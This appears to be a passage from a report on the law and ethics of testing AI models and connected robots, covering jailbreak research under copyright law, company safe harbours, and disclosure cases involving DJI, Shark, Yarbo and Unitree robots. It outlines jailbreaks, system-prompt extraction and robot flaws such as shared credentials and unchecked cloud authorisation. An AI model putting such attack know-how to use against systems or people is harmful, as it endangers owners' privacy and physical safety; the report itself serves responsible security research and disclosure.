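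- **Jailbreak prompts:** A model's safeguards do not control access to it, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through in ordinary use. The model also processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

The Register also found no proof that section 1201 had deterred anyone. One research team had cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. The image-generation company Midjourney had twice banned the artist Reid Southen for showing that its model reproduced copyrighted images, but Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. In both cases the obstacle was the company's control of its own service, which an exemption would not have changed. The Register thought an exemption could even do harm by implying that research outside it was illegal.

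The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed with most of this but still supported an exemption. It thought a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumventing a technical measure. It also gave more weight than the Register did to researchers' statements that the law discouraged them.

The Hacking Policy Council had supported the request but saw the refusal as partly good news. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, two Council representatives argue that researchers threatened under section 1201 for using these techniques can now cite the Register's reasoning. They warn that breaking encryption for AI research with a purpose other than security is probably still unlawful.

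That warning applies to robots more than to chatbots. If a robot carries an encrypted copy of its vision-language-action model, a tester may have to break the encryption to study it. The Register's reasoning about prompts would not help, and the security exemption would apply only if the tester was looking for a security flaw. Someone studying why the robot mistakes glass doors for open passages could have neither protection. A tester can avoid the problem by giving the robot instructions and watching what it does, but then loses the advantages of white-box access.

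In the next round, now under way, the Register of Copyrights said on 28 October 2026 that she intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, confirms that the security research exemption is among the renewals. If the Librarian accepts the recommendation, that exemption will last until October 2030.

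The Office also opened ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions for comment. Supporters have until 7 December 2026, opponents until 22 February 2027, and replies are due by 22 March. Gayed mentions classes for captioning, smart televisions, video games and repair, but not AI research. Petitions closed in August, so if AI research is not among the ten, its supporters will probably have to wait for the following round.

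### Britain and the EU

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a program or data on any computer. Prosecutors do not have to show that the person did damage or meant to, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act contains no defence for security research. Buyers who test their own robots offline face little risk of committing that offence, because they can authorise the access themselves, but they cannot authorise access to the vendor's server. The Act also makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for such crimes, which is a reason to publish descriptions instead of working exploits.

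In December 2025 the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. His statement gives testers no legal protection, so a tester in Britain should check whether legislation has followed before relying on such a defence.

Some EU states have gone further. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers, but lets each state decide.

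| Country | Position | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A legal defence since 2023, revised in 2024 | Prompt reports to the organisation and the national cyber centre, no more intrusion than necessary, no publication without the centre's consent |
| Portugal | A legal defence since December 2025 | An immediate report to the owner and the national cyber centre, no profit beyond normal pay, no disruption, deletion of data within ten days of the fix |
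| Germany | A ministry draft in November 2024 that lapsed when the government fell | The draft required an intention to report the weakness and access no wider than necessary |

Germany's present coalition promised security researchers legal certainty in its 2025 coalition agreement, but researchers cannot rely on that promise in court.

Belgium's rules are particularly relevant to robot testers because a public agency decides whether they can publish, so a vendor cannot keep a tester silent by ignoring a report. The agency could still refuse, and a tester who publishes anyway risks losing the protection. Portugal's ban on extra profit may rule out bounties, because it is unclear whether a one-off reward counts as normal pay.

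These defences also apply only in the country that grants them. A tester in Lisbon who probes a robot's server in Virginia may have a defence in Portugal but not in the United States.

### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

AI researchers asked companies to provide some of the protection that the law did not. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and found that none offered comprehensive protection. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into an account, and left out jailbreaks and harmful output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

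"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it withholds most of the details to protect the researchers. Midjourney had banned one of the paper's authors, Southen. The wider evidence came from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work, and the authors acknowledge that this left out anyone the risk had deterred entirely. The Register of Copyrights noted that the paper gave no specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped. That is a fair criticism of the legal claim, but it doesn't weaken the evidence on suspensions.

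Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim under section 1201, and waive conflicting terms of use. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

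Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer an appeal and restore accounts it suspended by mistake. It would not restrict research merely because the results might be bad for business. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that companies would not choose who tests their systems.

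In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, report flaws promptly, and normally keep them secret for 90 days. If they came across private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

For robot testers, protection from being locked out is at least as important as protection from lawsuits, because a vendor can keep its promise not to sue and still ban a tester. A banned chatbot researcher may have to open a new account, but a banned robot tester could be left with $20,000 of hardware that no longer works.

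### What companies have adopted

OpenAI was the first company to respond. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found that no major developer yet offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

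IBM (2025) published a safe harbour policy that month. Its definition of good-faith research closely follows the Justice Department's, but it requires testers to avoid harm to IBM as well as to individuals and the public. IBM probably means damage to its systems, but a more cautious reader might wonder whether an accurate but embarrassing report also counts as harm. IBM could clarify this in a few words.

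The clearest attempt at a common standard is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) announced on 20 January 2026. HackerOne already had a standard statement for security research, and this one covers tests of AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety and other research on unintended behaviour, which older safe harbours tended to leave out. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said it builds on the Justice Department's policy.

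Each company has to adopt the safe harbour statement for its own systems, because HackerOne cannot grant this protection on behalf of its customers. A tester should look for the statement in the vendor's policy and check that it covers the robot as well as the website.

More robot makers have promised not to sue testers than have promised to keep testers' accounts open. One reason may be that a company that never planned to sue anyone can make the first promise while changing little, whereas keeping accounts open means changing how it detects and blocks abuse.

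### Could a safe harbour protect criminals?

Companies reasonably worry that if they promise to leave researchers alone, criminals could claim to be researchers. A person trying to get a model to explain how to make a weapon may send the same prompts as a researcher testing whether it will.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what testers do, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. The court or reviewer would check whether they reported the flaw, kept it secret for the agreed time, stayed in scope and deleted private data. A criminal who did none of this would have no protection, even if they called the work research. The company would also remain free to act against misuse.

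Judging good faith after the fact answers the objection to a legal safe harbour fairly well, because lawsuits come after the event anyway. It works less well for account suspensions. A company that sees dangerous prompts has to decide within minutes whether to block them, and a later finding of bad faith cannot undo an answer the model has already given. This makes the proposal to approve some researchers in advance important. Those researchers would spend time getting approved and lose some independence, but the company would have a basis for leaving their accounts open.

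Robots make the timing problem worse because a later judgement cannot undo an injury. A robot maker could reasonably protect testers' accounts while still stopping any robot that moves dangerously near people, provided it restores service once the tester has explained the test.

The objection also depends on the assumption that the safe harbour would make crime easier, which is doubtful because criminals usually act without permission. The threat of losing an account matters little to them, and much more to a university researcher whose next three papers depend on having one.

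### One robot, from purchase to publication

Suppose a researcher in the United States buys a new humanoid robot from a maker that bans reverse engineering in its terms and offers testers no safe harbour. The researcher opens the robot, copies the encrypted firmware, bypasses the encryption, and discovers a key that every robot of that model shares.

Copying the storage is unlikely to violate the CFAA, because the researcher owns the computer, but it does breach the contract. Copying the program also raises an ordinary copyright question, though American courts have accepted copying as fair use where people needed it to study how a program works. If the maker sues over the contract, it may struggle to prove much loss from the copying alone. It may have more success asking a court to forbid publication.

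Bypassing the encryption would normally violate section 1201, but the security exemption should apply. The researcher acquired the robot lawfully and should be able to show that the work was meant to find security flaws. Running the decrypted software with the motors disconnected would help show that the environment was designed to avoid harm. Without the exemption, the maker could claim statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Prosecutors could bring charges only if the violation was wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so a researcher who sells the findings has more reason to be careful than one who gives them away.

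A researcher who tries the key on the maker's server or a stranger's robot faces much greater legal risk. Neither belongs to the researcher, so the CFAA applies, and the section 1201 exemption is no defence to it. A federal prosecutor might decline to prosecute under the Justice Department's policy, but the server's owner could still sue.

What the researcher publishes matters as much as the decision to publish:

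| Publication | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A description of the weakness and the affected models | Lowest risk, apart from the contract and any terms accepted when reporting it |
| Short extracts of code that prove the point | Often defensible as fair use |
| The whole decrypted firmware | Probably copyright infringement, and it could lose the researcher the exemption |
| A tool that decrypts the firmware, or the key itself | May break the ban on circumvention tools, which the exemption does not lift |
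| Recordings or account details found in storage | A privacy claim by the people affected, which the maker cannot waive |

The legal risk of publishing tools is real. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. The magazine was not doing security research, but little in the court's reasoning would protect someone who posts a decryption tool for robots.

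A maker that adopted the wording proposed by Longpre and colleagues would give up its own claims over access, encryption and contract. The researcher would still need to keep other people's data out of the publication, respect the rights of companies whose code the robot contains, and stay off computers that the maker does not control.

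## Limits on testing live robots and shared cloud services

A tester who is entitled to examine a robot may find that its credentials also work on thousands of robots belonging to strangers. This happened in 2026 with DJI's Romo vacuum cleaner, Shark's vacuum cleaners and Yarbo's garden robots. All three testers had to prove the problem without intruding on other people's homes, and they used different methods to do so.

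The problem is probably common. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of known weaknesses in robots and related software. Attackers could exploit 167 of the 255 robot-specific weaknesses over a network with no login and no action by the user, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, though this is not a count of attacks.

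### How one robot's credentials reach the rest

Many household robots stay connected to a broker, a server that passes messages between robots, phone apps and the vendor. The broker sorts messages into topics, and each robot should be able to use only its own topics. This requires authentication to identify the connecting device and authorisation to determine which topics it may read from or write to.

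In the Romo and Shark cases, authentication worked but authorisation failed. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State called the Shark flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure", as Rogerson (2026) reports in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, because the broker accepts the tester's device as a legitimate participant and sends it readable messages.

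Every affected Yarbo robot also had a hidden remote-access service, according to *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), the catalogue entry from AHA!, the hacker group through which the tester disclosed the flaw. Anyone who combined this service with the password that all the robots shared could take full control of them over the internet.

| | DJI Romo | Shark | Yarbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Status data from about 6,700 robots in 24 countries, and a few floor plans | Messages from 1,517,605 serial numbers in 24 hours | Over 11,000 robots worldwide, with about 5,400 in the United States and Europe shown on a map, and some owners' email addresses and Wi-Fi passwords |
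| Controlled | The tester's own robot and, by his account, a friend's | Two robots the tester had bought | A robot in upstate New York and a consenting owner's robot |
| Consent | From the people whose robots he singled out, but not from the thousands on his map | Not needed for the robots he controlled, and not obtained from the owners he observed | From one owner and the journalist, with none reported in New York |
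| Vendor's reaction | An incomplete patch, finished two days later | Over four months without a fix, then a patch a week after publication | Reassurance at first, then an apology and partial fixes a day after publication |

### DJI Romo: thousands of robots on a map

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with the company's servers, then extracted the private token that proved he was its owner. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that roughly 7,000 vacuums responded to him as if he owned them too.

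In a live demonstration on 10 February, his laptop catalogued 6,700 robots in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 messages. The messages included serial numbers, the rooms the robots were cleaning and the obstacles they met.

The best evidence came from one Romo that Thomas Ricker, a journalist at The Verge, had at home for review. Ricker supplied its serial number, and Azdoufal could see that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. He also retrieved an accurate floor plan. Ricker could check these details against his home, which nobody could do for the thousands of anonymous robots on the map.

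Azdoufal was more careful with cameras. He said he had tested remote viewing with a friend, and he showed the reporter only his own robot's video. An acquaintance in France used a read-only version of the tool to watch his own Romo. By the day of the demonstration, DJI had blocked video and remote control of other people's robots. The Verge does not describe Azdoufal driving a stranger's robot or looking through its camera.

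He argued that he had broken no rules, since he used only his own token and the servers sent the rest unprompted. That fairly describes how the flaw worked, but it is a weak defence for collecting the data. His token entitled him only to his own robot's data, and he knew he was receiving more than that once the first few strangers' robots appeared.

About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the problem the previous week. It later said that it had found the flaw itself in late January and released a patch on 8 February, but that the patch did not reach every server until 10 February. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. By the morning after the demonstration, his tool could not reach any robots, including his own.

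DJI also said that nearly all the activity it identified came from researchers "testing their own devices". This seems to refer only to live video, because Azdoufal had received other data from thousands of homes. He also said that some flaws remained, including one that let users view their own robot's video without its security PIN. DJI fixed that flaw by late February and paid him the $30,000 bounty, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

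### Shark: two owned robots, then a day of watching

A researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and extracted the digital certificate that identifies it to Amazon's cloud. The certificate also let him read messages from and send commands to other Shark robots throughout the same cloud region, a geographical cluster of Amazon data centres.

To prove this, he bought a second vacuum of a different model. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that he used the first robot's certificate to take control of the second and watch live video from its camera. The test showed that the flaw extended across robots and models, without involving anyone else's home. CyberInsider (2026) reports that he also found an older firmware version that enforced stricter permissions, so not every Shark certificate had the flaw.

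He then watched the region for 24 hours and saw over 10.5 million messages from 1,517,605 serial numbers. About 44% of these robots (673,816) gave a reply associated with the command feature. That figure estimates how many robots might accept a stranger's command, but it is little help in estimating how many carry a certificate that could send one. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) quotes the researcher as saying that the second number was even harder to estimate.

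Reports differ on how he got the replies. Tom's Hardware says the robots "replied to a command probe". Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says he observed them communicating with the cloud and did not test them individually. Even by only listening, he would have collected strangers' data. If he sent the probe, he also sent a message, perhaps a harmless one, to a very large number of machines without their owners' consent. Testers who publish such counts should say which method they used.

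SharkNinja, the manufacturer, responded slowly. The researcher reported the flaw on 1 March and got an acknowledgement on 12 March, although the company promises one within three business days. On 27 April, SharkNinja said the report was under review. The researcher says the company also played down the severity and questioned whether the flaw deserved a CVE identifier. On 3 July it promised to finish by 10 July, but did not. He published his findings on 13 July, 134 days after his report, without the exploit code. The flaw was fixed by 20 July, entirely in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything.

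### Yarbo: a mower, a journalist and an unknown garden

Yarbo's robots weigh about 200 pounds, drive on tank treads, and push or pull attachments that mow, trim or clear snow. Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, found that they all had the same administrator password, and that firmware updates restored it if an owner changed it. He also said that a remote command could release the robot after someone pressed its emergency stop.

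An earlier demonstration was arguably more dangerous than the one that made headlines, in which a mower drove onto a journalist. On a video call with Sean Hollister of The Verge, Makris took over a robot that was mowing beside a house in upstate New York and steered it with an onscreen joystick. Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, does not say whether the owner gave permission. The blades were presumably spinning, and the two men could see only what the robot's camera showed, so they could not have known whether a child or a pet was behind it.

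Makris could also retrieve owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and coordinates. Hollister used these to find two owners in California, Wayne Yu and Matt Petach, who confirmed that the data were real and let him name them. They consented after Makris and Hollister had seen their passwords, and Yu said he was uncomfortable about it.

Petach then allowed a test on his own robot. He joined by video from Southern California, and Makris from Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away. Hollister, alone at the house, lay down in the robot's path. As precautions, the blades weren't spinning and the robot drove in reverse so that its treads would reach him first. It climbed onto his chest and pinned him to the ground until Makris backed it off. Hollister concluded that the experiment "wasn't quite as safe as I thought".

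Hollister was a willing participant, but his safety depended on an internet connection to Germany. Nobody else was there to press the stop button or lift the machine if the connection dropped. A test with a sandbag would have shown just as well that the robot did not stop for an obstacle.

The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists the danger to the person in the mower's path as a harm that the flaws caused. The AI-generated entry wrongly identifies that person as the researcher. It is still odd and a little damning that the physical danger on record came from the demonstration.

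Yarbo had first told Makris that his robot was "completely secure" and under his exclusive control. Makris contacted the company on 12 April, found no security contact, and published on 7 May without waiting for a fix. The next day Yarbo (2026) posted a statement in which its co-founder, Kenneth Kohlmann, accepted the core findings and apologised. The company had temporarily disabled the remote-access connections and reset the shared passwords.

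Yarbo initially planned to keep remote access for authorised staff. Hollister (2026) reports in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* that, after further questions, the company agreed to remove the hidden service and let owners decide whether to install it. Separate credentials for each robot took longer. Yarbo was still developing them at its first progress update, and said in a later update that the key improvements were in place.

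### How much proof is enough

A vulnerability report needs to show that credentials from one robot work on another that belongs to a different account. The tester can show this with a second robot. If buying one is too expensive, as it often is with a humanoid, a consenting owner can supply their robot's serial number, as Ricker did. The tester can then read one harmless value from that robot, such as the battery level, and ask the owner to confirm it.

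Once the vendor can reproduce the result, data from more strangers' robots show only how widespread the problem is. The vendor can usually count its own robots from its logs, so a tester should first ask it for that count. The count matters when a vendor disputes the severity, as SharkNinja reportedly did. Such a dispute is a reasonable argument for some measurement by the tester, but not obviously for watching a whole region for a day.

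A short sample could give a rough answer. Suppose a tester listens for a few minutes on two occasions, counting *a* different robots the first time and *b* the second, with *c* appearing both times. If every robot is equally likely to appear, the total is roughly

N ≈ ab / c

Two samples of 10,000 robots each, with 67 robots in both, give an estimate of about 1.5 million, close to what tokay0 counted in a day. Robots that are cleaning send more messages, so they are more likely to appear in both samples, which makes the estimate too low. Even an underestimate would show a vendor that the problem is large. But the method collects identifiers from nearly 20,000 strangers' robots, so testers should make the request to the vendor first.

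The tester has to recognise robots it has already counted without keeping a list of their serial numbers. It should replace each serial number with a code computed using a secret key, then destroy the key after counting. An ordinary hash, a fixed scrambled code computed without a key, is too easy to reverse. A Romo serial number has 14 digits, so a computer making ten billion guesses a second could try all the possibilities, at most 100 trillion, in under three hours.

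### Rules for testing a fleet

| Rule | Support in vendors' policies | Support from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Use two robots you own, or one whose owner consents | DJI requires consent before testers touch another user's account | Shark, and Ricker's Romo |
| Stop once you have proved the flaw | SharkNinja requires it | The Romo map and the Shark count added scale, not proof |
| Take the least data needed | Yarbo, UBTECH and SharkNinja have versions of this | Passwords and floor plans in the Yarbo and Romo cases |
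| Send no commands to unknown robots | Only indirectly, through rules on consent and safety | The mower in New York |
| Remove blades and keep a person at the stop button | Only general duties to avoid danger | The test on Hollister |
| Record every access | DJI and Yarbo ask for evidence from the test | DJI's difficulty in accounting for all the activity it found |

Policies already cover data fairly well. Under SharkNinja's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, testers "must stop" once they establish that a vulnerability exists or encounter sensitive data. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has almost the same sentence, which suggests a common template. If tokay0 took over his second vacuum before the 24-hour watch, a strict reading of this rule would have required him to stop before he counted any strangers' robots.

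SharkNinja also forbids testers to use an exploit to "pivot to other systems". The ban presumably does not cover a second robot that the tester owns, but an explicit exception would help. Without one, the safest way to prove this kind of flaw could break the rules.

SharkNinja has also tightened its policy in other ways. The version online in January 2026 asked testers only to wait a reasonable time before publishing. By August, testers had to delete sensitive data and keep a vulnerability secret until SharkNinja confirmed a fix or gave written permission. It is unclear which version was in force when tokay0 published. The later one would have required him to stay silent, even though the fix came only after he went public.

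Requirements to delete data can conflict with requirements to keep evidence. One version of DJI's bounty terms forbids testers to download or store its data "under any circumstances", but DJI elsewhere asks them to retain and submit relevant data from their tests. UBTECH forbids testers to store or record business-related information they reach during a test, intentionally or not. The sensible way to satisfy both requirements is to record the access but not the content. A log entry could give the time, a code for the robot, the type of data and any command sent, but not the data itself, such as a floor plan. The vendor could then match the log against its records and separate the tester's activity from a criminal's. DJI said a handful of accesses might not have come from researchers, and good logs might have explained some of them.

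Policies give much less guidance on robot movement. DJI forbids testers to significantly compromise flight safety, and Yarbo's policy, issued after the hack, forbids them to "impair public safety". Both rules are sound, but neither specifies where a tester should stand or what to disconnect.

The rule about blades comes from the Yarbo case. It requires removing the blades because a tester who is attacking a robot's software can't rely on that software to keep them still. Yarbo excludes "physical disassembly" from its safe harbour, and an unusually strict reader might think this covers unscrewing the blades for safety. Detaching the whole mowing attachment, which customers do anyway, should avoid the problem. The person at the stop button also needs to be able to cut the power in a way that no remote command can reverse.

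A humanoid robot can fall, so even a command to stop could be dangerous if the robot is on a staircase or carrying boiling water. That is a strong reason to send no commands at all to strangers' humanoids. On the tester's own second robot, the first command should be one that moves nothing, such as changing a status light, and walking tests should wait until the robot hangs from an overhead frame.

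### Are dramatic demonstrations worth the risk?

Makris published immediately because he thought Yarbo and companies like it would not learn unless someone shamed them publicly. Yarbo's response partly supported his view. Its customer support had described remote access as a safe diagnostic feature, but the company apologised for it within a day of publication. Live demonstrations can also show that a company's assurances are false. Without one, The Verge might have printed DJI's claim that it had already fixed the Romo flaw.

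But a demonstration can hurt the people it is meant to protect, and publishing before a fix gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. Yarbo owners who had disconnected their robots as a precaution had to reconnect them to receive the security update. Withholding the exploit code, as tokay0 did, reduces the risk, but perhaps by less than it used to, because a capable attacker may need only a description of the flaw. Azdoufal, who is not a security professional, got into DJI's system with the help of an AI coding assistant while trying to build a toy.

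The Shark case suggests that publicity can get a flaw fixed without a stunt. The researcher took control only of his own vacuums. SharkNinja left the flaw open for 134 days after his private report, then fixed it within seven days of publication. But this is only one case, and the company had already promised a fix for early July, so it may have been close to finishing anyway.

For Yarbo, publishing the findings along with the test on Petach's robot would probably have been enough. Makris had Petach's permission and could steer the robot from another continent. He could have driven it into a sandbag while Petach or a friend stood by, ready to cut the power. The video would have been less memorable than one of a journalist pinned under a mower, but it would have shown the same flaws. Taking over the stranger's mower in New York is harder to justify, because a consenting owner's robot could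 have shown them too.

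## Reporting to a robot maker: five Unitree cases, deadlines and refusals

SharkNinja and Yarbo both acted faster once the public knew about their robots' flaws. Unitree has a longer record with outside testers, who published five sets of vulnerabilities in its robots between March 2025 and August 2026. Most of the testers kept dated notes of their dealings with the company. Unitree had no address for security reports at the start of this period but was paying bounties by the end.

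| Case | First contact | Publication | Days between | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 backdoor | 2 December 2023, in a tweet | 21 March 2025 | 475 | Access key revoked after 477 or 478 days |
| UniPwn (Go2, B2, G1, H1) | 14 May 2025 | 20 September 2025 | 129 | None by 7 October 2025, after 146 days |
| Go2 flaws | 29 October 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 121 | Patch after 118 days, but probably not for every flaw in education models |
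| Firmware key | None | 26 February 2026 | No notice | None recorded |
| G1 takeover | Probably May 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Roughly 90 to 120 | Cloud fix in about two months, firmware five days after publication |

### The Go1 backdoor

The Go1, a robot dog that Unitree released in 2021, started a remote-access service every time it booted. Anyone with the right access key could use the service to control the robot and reach the network it was on. The robot's documentation did not mention it, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). (AHA! is a CVE numbering authority as well as a hacker group.)

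Andreas Makris, who later exposed flaws in Yarbo's mowers, and Kevin Finisterre, who had turned down $30,000 from DJI, confirmed the flaw on each other's robots. Axios reported in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could also have been vulnerable at some point.

The 475 days in the table may overstate how slowly Unitree responded, because the count starts with a tweet about a suspected but unconfirmed backdoor, which a company could easily miss. The researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed Unitree only the next day. Unitree then revoked the key within two days and shut down the whole service on 29 March, so it could evidently act quickly when the fix was on a server and the problem was already public. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* reports that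 a second weakness remained: a widely known default login that owners could not change without breaking some of the robot's functions.

Unitree denied that it had planted a backdoor. Its statement, in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the key from the cloud company that ran the service, and said the loss had nothing to do with Unitree's own security management. That is a weak defence, because Unitree chose the service and installed it. Unitree also argued that it had hidden nothing, since any user could see the files by logging in with the default password, which was itself the second weakness.

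The company assured customers that the newer Go2, B2, H1 and G1 had never used this service and were unaffected by the Go1 flaw. This was true, but less than six months later the same two researchers published a way to take over all four models.

### UniPwn: 129 days without a fix

UniPwn is the attack on Unitree's Bluetooth set-up that relies on universal credentials. Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, give a dated account of their attempts to report it:

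- **14 May 2025:** Finisterre writes to 13 addresses, including sales, marketing and human resources. Unitree soon mentions a possible future bounty programme.
- **28–29 May:** Unitree creates a security address. It turns down an in-person demonstration and a request to lend the researchers a robot.
- **26 June:** Unitree apologises for its late reply and asks for more time.
- **20 July:** Unitree writes that fixes would take "quarters or years" and mentions a forthcoming security portal.
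- **25 July:** Unitree starts marketing a new humanoid, and the researchers hear nothing more.
- **20 September:** The researchers publish the flaw with a working exploit.

On 29 September Unitree said publicly that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates had not fixed the weakness.

In a harsher summary in the same document, the researchers also write that Unitree never acknowledged the report. Their dated entries contradict this, because they show that Unitree replied several times, though it never committed to a date. The researchers did not make it easy either. The subject line of their first email began "First, and last attempt", and none of the entries records them sending Unitree a full technical report. The two sides were still negotiating the terms when the correspondence ended. But Makris had posted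 the universal keys on X in July, so from then on Unitree could see a large part of the problem for itself.

Publishing a working exploit put owners at risk, especially because an infected robot could spread the attack to other robots within Bluetooth range, but it also alerted owners to the problem. In IEEE Spectrum's report, Mayoral-Vilches advised them to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks.

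Old weaknesses can last a long time in robots already in use. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) describes a May 2026 video in which Benn Jordan ran commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password setting, much as UniPwn does. His robot may have been running old firmware, but many other people's robots may be too.

### The Go2 flaws and a leaked report

Unitree responded very differently to Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai five months after Finisterre's first email. They had found two ways to run their own code with full control of a Go2, one through the robot's internal messaging system and one through actions stored in the phone app. On 29 October 2025 they asked Unitree where to report them, and the company answered the next day. By 18 November its engineers had reproduced both.

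The process still had one serious failure, a leak of the technical report. Laflamme had put the report at a private, trackable web address and given it only to Unitree. On 6 November someone passed the report on, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted the link on X, apparently without knowing it was confidential. The researcher deleted the post after the testers got in touch. Laflamme does not know how the link got out.

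An unknown number of people could therefore have read about the attack 110 days before Unitree released its patch. After a leak like this, a tester could reasonably shorten the embargo, because attackers may already have the information that owners lack. Laflamme and Ruikai kept to their embargo and moved the conversation from email to Telegram. Testers can limit the damage from a leak by describing the weakness first and sending a working attack only when the vendor's engineers need it.

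Unitree released a patch on 24 February 2026, three days before Laflamme published. But one of the two flaws, in the messaging system, will probably remain in the education models. Laflamme attributes this to the nature and requirements of that version. Universities buy it largely because their own programs can control the robot directly, and the flaw lets other people on the same network control it too. Unitree could in principle keep this access but require a login. Until it does, a university should put the robot on a dedicated network.

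The UniPwn and Go2 disclosures took 129 and 121 days, but only one ended with a patch. Giving a vendor more time is therefore not enough if nobody there is working on the problem.

### Two verdicts in one week

In September 2025 Makris decided to publish any further Unitree vulnerabilities without telling the company first. The next one was in the way Unitree's robots check firmware updates. They accept any correctly formatted update made with keys that anyone can extract from the company's software, so an attacker could build a modified update and install it. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) announced the flaw, and Makris released a tool for exploiting it the same day. AHA! said that nobody had tried to notify Unitree, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications".

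AHA! gives two dates for its announcement, 26 and 28 February 2026. The earlier date is probably right, because NVD received the entry just after midnight on 27 February (*CVE-2026-1442*, 2026).

Within about a day, Laflamme published the opposite judgement. He wrote that Unitree's teams "always responded promptly and respected our work as security researchers", although he thought the company needed more security staff.

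Both judgements can be accurate, because they describe different periods. Makris and Finisterre dealt with Unitree before it had a working reporting channel, and Laflamme dealt with it while the company was trying to repair its reputation after UniPwn. But Laflamme's account is better evidence of how Unitree treated reports in early 2026, because he had sent one. Unitree's Security Response Center had been open for 41 days when Makris took the firmware flaw to AHA! on 30 December.

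Makris had good reason to distrust Unitree, but giving notice would have had little downside. He and AHA! spent 58 days preparing the announcement, and Unitree could have used that time to start work on digitally signed updates, the remedy AHA! suggests. Not notifying Unitree probably did limited harm, because an attacker would normally need special access to a robot to install a modified update, and AHA! knew of no public way to do it without the owner noticing. The same choice would be much harder to defend for a flaw like UniPwn, which attackers can exploit from a distance.

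### The G1 takeover and what changed

Laflamme's next report was about the G1. Anyone nearby could request the robot's encrypted key over Bluetooth, and Unitree's cloud service would decrypt it for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. The key gave access to the Wi-Fi settings, where another bug gave the attacker full control. Laflamme also found a flaw that gave full control to someone on the robot's own network. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* scores that flaw at 8.7 out of 10.

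In 2025 one set of credentials worked on five Unitree models. This attacker had to obtain the key to a particular G1, which is an improvement, but Unitree undid much of it by letting its cloud service give out the keys.

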